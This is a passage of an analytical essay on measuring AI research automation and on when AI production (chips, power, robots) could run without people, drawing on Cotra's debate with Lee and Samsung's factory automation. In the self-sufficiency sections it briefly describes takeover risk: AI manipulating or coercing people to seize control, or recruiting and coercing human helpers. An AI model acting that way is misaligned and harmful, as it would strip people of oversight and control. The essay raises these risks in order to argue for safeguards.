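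Researchers' time is probably the most useful of these measures for the thresholds. Suppose a team's members used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and 5 reviewing it, and now spend 5 writing and 20 reviewing. AI has taken over much of the coding, and review may be the next bottleneck. If they stopped doing some activity entirely for a year and the work continued, that would be an unplanned removal test for that activity. People would still work in the rest of the company, so this would show adequacy for one activity at most.

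Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking capital's share of research spending, meaning the part that goes on things like computing power instead of people. Companies could report this share easily, but it can rise without any automation. If a company that spends $8 billion a year on computing and $2 billion on staff doubles its computing budget to train larger models, capital's share rises from 80% to 89%. A high share also doesn't mean that people are dispensable, because a company could spend 99% of its budget on chips and still produce nothing without the staff it employs with the other 1%.

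For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together. If AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more alarming than either change alone. They suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals, which would avoid some of the secrecy that made METR's report hard to check. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources.

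None of these measures directly shows whether faster AI research will keep making itself faster. Cunningham and colleagues examine that question in a September 2026 paper. A simplified example shows why it is hard to answer. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another 5%, which produces another 2.5%, and so on. Ignoring compounding, the total approaches 20%, and the improvements shrink toward zero unless something else, such as more chips, sustains them. If each improvement leads to another that is 90% as large, the total approaches 100%. If each leads to one at least as large as itself, the total grows without limit until something else about the process changes.

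Telling these cases apart would require measuring precisely how much extra progress each improvement in AI causes, because the outcome changes so much as the ratio approaches one. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic is much too wide for that. Even a precise measurement wouldn't settle whether AI research had reached parity. A feedback loop could sustain itself while people still made every important decision, if AI made those people productive enough. AI could also reach parity in a field where the loop was dying out because new ideas had become too hard to find.

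## Producing AI without humans: chips, power and robots

AI could do all of AI research and still depend on people to make its chips and keep the power on. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra treats AI production as a separate domain that covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power plants. Much of this work is physical, so automating it requires robots as well as better models.

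### A self-sufficient AI population

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 5 January 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone for this domain. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human suddenly died, indefinitely or at least until it neared hard physical limits. The population includes chips, factories, power supply and robots as well as software.

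The AI systems would first have to maintain and eventually replace the machines they run on. They could improve their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but those improvements would run out. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with their own pollution, and protection against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks AI clearly can't do all this today.

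Self-sufficiency is harder to reach than adequacy, which requires only that AI can produce some output without people. Suppose an AI population runs on 100 million chips that last five years each. It needs 20 million new chips a year to stay the same size. If AI alone could make 4 million a year, AI production would have reached adequacy, but the number of chips would fall towards 20 million. It would fall further if the remaining AI systems were too few to keep the factories running. The same arithmetic applies to robots, power plants and factory equipment.

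Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment, as in the earlier example of power plants that people still run. Cotra calls this "a feature rather than a bug". She expects only a short lag between ability and deployment in the AI industry because it is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and because AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that move too slowly. Anyone who expects a longer lag has an important disagreement with her about the future, which a definition based only on ability would hide.

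Cotra also focuses on self-sufficiency because she is interested in AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she warns in Planned Obsolescence that AI might take control while it still needed people, by manipulating or coercing them, so safeguards should be in place before AI becomes self-sufficient.

### Cotra and Lee on robots

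In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra debates Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee's median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Lee's main reason is that useful robots spread slowly even once they work. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still need years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. Lee doesn't think anyone is close to a prototype humanoid robot with all the necessary human abilities,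 and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to the 100 million or a billion robots that could replace people.

Cotra points out that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects the main reason they aren't very useful is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI would have many robots to control as soon as it arrived. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, which a robot will distort if it grips too hard and fail to pick up if it grips too softly.

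Lee also stresses that a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week isn't worth buying. The number of robots in service is roughly annual production multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If the world made 10 million robots a year, it could keep 100 million working if they lasted ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if they lasted a week. Repairs would extend their lives, but would require labor from people or other robots.

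Cotra suggests that if production of good robots were doubling every year, we should extrapolate that growth. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably. Ten years ago Waymo's software already handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99%.

Robots may not be the only way to produce AI without humans. Cotra can imagine AI far more intelligent than people designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks it could take decades. This part of their disagreement will be hard to settle in advance because there is no trend to extrapolate.

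### Tacit knowledge and the profit from automation

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by reading and experimenting. The first answer seems stronger while people are still there to learn from. Experiments in a chip factory use up wafers and machine time, so an AI population that had to rediscover much of the knowledge might run short of working chips before it finished.

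Lee is less sure about the profits. Replacing a factory's workers saves their salaries, but the machines might not run much faster. Cotra and the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, argued that building more factories would bring the larger gain. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and the United States lacks trained staff for new plants. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but suspected that companies are short of expertise, since they have probably already automated most routine tasks. If he is right, AI that could diagnose a faulty machine might increase chip production far more than a robot that carries boxes.

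The incentives to train AI are also weaker further up the supply chain. A chipmaker has good reason to do it for its own factory, but the factory needs parts from thousands of small suppliers, few of which could justify the expense. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work, so her forecast depends heavily on robots that can take on unfamiliar jobs.

### How many people AI would still need

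Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra thinks weaker versions may matter more for policy. One could track how many people an AI population needs and how much those people have to know. She guesses the number is now tens of millions. Later, unskilled workers might wear cameras and earpieces while AI told them what to do. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people tolerated it.

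AI production would still fall short of adequacy by the removal test at that stage, because output would stop without the workers. But their expertise would no longer protect anyone. Cotra worries that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could find enough willing helpers or coerce people into helping.

Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands without reaching zero, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be in Chile for the other 1%. Suppose 200,000 mines, factories and power plants each need one person available at all hours. Covering every shift takes about five people per site, or a million in total, even if each works only a few minutes a day. But if every site could wait a week for help, and each worker could visit five sites a week, 40,000 people would be enough. The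 number therefore depends on how long sites can wait for help as well as on what robots can do.

### What chip factories still need people for

Both forecasters would watch how many humanoid robots there are and how well they work. Cotra would also map the whole industry behind AI, from power production to TSMC's factories, and track which tasks people still do. If automation didn't take over more of those tasks in the next few years, she would push back her forecast for self-sufficiency. Lee would be less impressed by specialised machines, since he expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job and leave a person to do the rest.

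A strike at Samsung in the spring of 2026 was something like a partial removal test. It reduced output by more than half on the company's foundry lines, which make chips for other companies, but by only 18% on its more automated memory lines, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire*. Memory output could fall further with no people at all, because managers and other staff keep working during a strike and many machines can run for a while before anyone has to service them.

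Samsung evidently didn't expect its production lines to run normally through a longer stoppage. More than half of its chip staff had signed up for an 18-day walkout in May, and six days beforehand the company cut the supply of new wafers and put equipment on standby. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* estimated that restarting and stabilising the lines afterwards could take two to three weeks. A last-minute pay deal ended the dispute, so nobody found out how much the factories could have produced during the walkout.

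Even modern chip factories need people to unpack products and move materials between floors, and older ones still rely on workers with carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. By November, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were working on shared charging standards for mobile robots so that they could use more of them, Chen reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (2026).

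Maintenance is probably harder to automate than carrying things. In September, Samsung set up a team to build robots for its chip factories, and the robots' first job is likely to be maintenance. The team was still planning the robots' routes and collecting data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Samsung has to standardise maintenance procedures before it can use the robots, because parts are in different places on different machines.

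Samsung has gone furthest in packaging, the stage at which it encloses finished chips. It claims that production staff fell by about 85% and equipment breakdowns by nearly 90% on the lines it has converted to run without people. Those lines are only a fraction of its packaging operation. Samsung aims to have factories with no workers by 2030, but its results so far look more like the path Lee expects, in which a few people remain to do whatever the machines can't.

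### What general-purpose robots can do

Humanoid robots did useful factory work in 2026, but each did a narrow job. The table draws on Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* and 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*.

| Robot and factory | Job | Time per item | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
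| Figure 02, BMW in the United States | Loading sheet-metal parts | About 50 seconds | Not published |
| Kuavo, a Chinese maker of car parts | Loading and unloading parts | 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker | Over 98% |
| Genie G2, a Chinese tablet factory | Final quality checks | 18 to 20 seconds, about as fast as people | Over 99.9% |

The last result shows that humanoids can match people at one job, but it comes from only four robots working one eight-hour shift. Figure 02 worked for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, always on the same operation. Centrum.cz reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, and that nobody has publicly shown that using them on a production line pays for itself.

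Small differences in reliability matter a lot when no people are present to clear up failures. A robot that takes 37 seconds per part and succeeds 98% of the time fails about twice an hour. The robots at the tablet factory handled 310 units an hour, so a 99.9% success rate means about one failure every three hours.

Unfamiliar places are a better test of generality. The robot company Figure reported in September that its robots completed 56% of trials of whole household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes they had never seen. Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. Although these are the company's own results and 44% of the trials were unfinished, they support Cotra's view that better training can make existing robot bodies much more useful.

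Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 but that output was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. So the number of humanoids is weak evidence for either side until more of them are put to practical use.

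### Forecasts for parity in AI production

Cotra's median forecast for parity in AI production, the point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, is mid-2032. Greenblatt's median forecast for a broader milestone is late 2034. According to Redwood Research, that milestone covers everything needed to maintain and improve AI's supply chain and to win wars, including mining, fully autonomous manufacturing and military strategy.

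Greenblatt's baseline makes parity very demanding here. People made enormous numbers of chips with the AI of 2020, so AI working alone would have to outproduce an industry that could operate quite well without newer AI. Self-sufficiency should be easier, because a small AI population could keep running on a small fraction of today's chip output. Yet in the debate with Lee, Cotra said she forecast a 50% chance of self-sufficiency within ten years, or by around 2036, about four years after her median for parity.

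Her definition of parity may explain this. She removes whatever AI the industry has at the time, and by 2032 companies might have rebuilt their factories so thoroughly around AI that people could hardly run them without it. AI could then reach parity while still producing too little to sustain itself. Or the two forecasts may be rough numbers that she never tried to reconcile.

Cotra expects automated AI research to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. After that, reaching adequacy and then parity in production would mostly require deploying AI and building enough robots. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move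 a heavy limb. Existing supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cotra's median forecast for parity in AI research is early 2030. If the surge began only then, three years of similar growth would end in 2033, slightly too late for her production forecast. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Cotra's date looks feasible if demand takes off earlier or AI speeds up the building, but hard to meet otherwise.

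Greenblatt's median forecast for his industrial and military milestone is close to his median for top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at remote work. He thinks either could come first. The industrial milestone needs many robots, but the AI controlling them could be well within the human range on key skills, because digging ore or assembling drones doesn't require outdoing the best physicists. If AI improves slowly, companies will have time to build those robots before AI surpasses the top experts. He expects the resulting economy to grow so fast that AI that does surpass them would follow fairly soon.

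If AI research accelerates sharply, the order is likely to be reversed, with AI surpassing the experts before there are enough robots. Greenblatt expects that AI to close the gap quickly unless governments or companies coordinate to slow it down. He also says that few people have seriously analysed how fast an automated industry could grow, and that his view of which milestone comes first could easily change.
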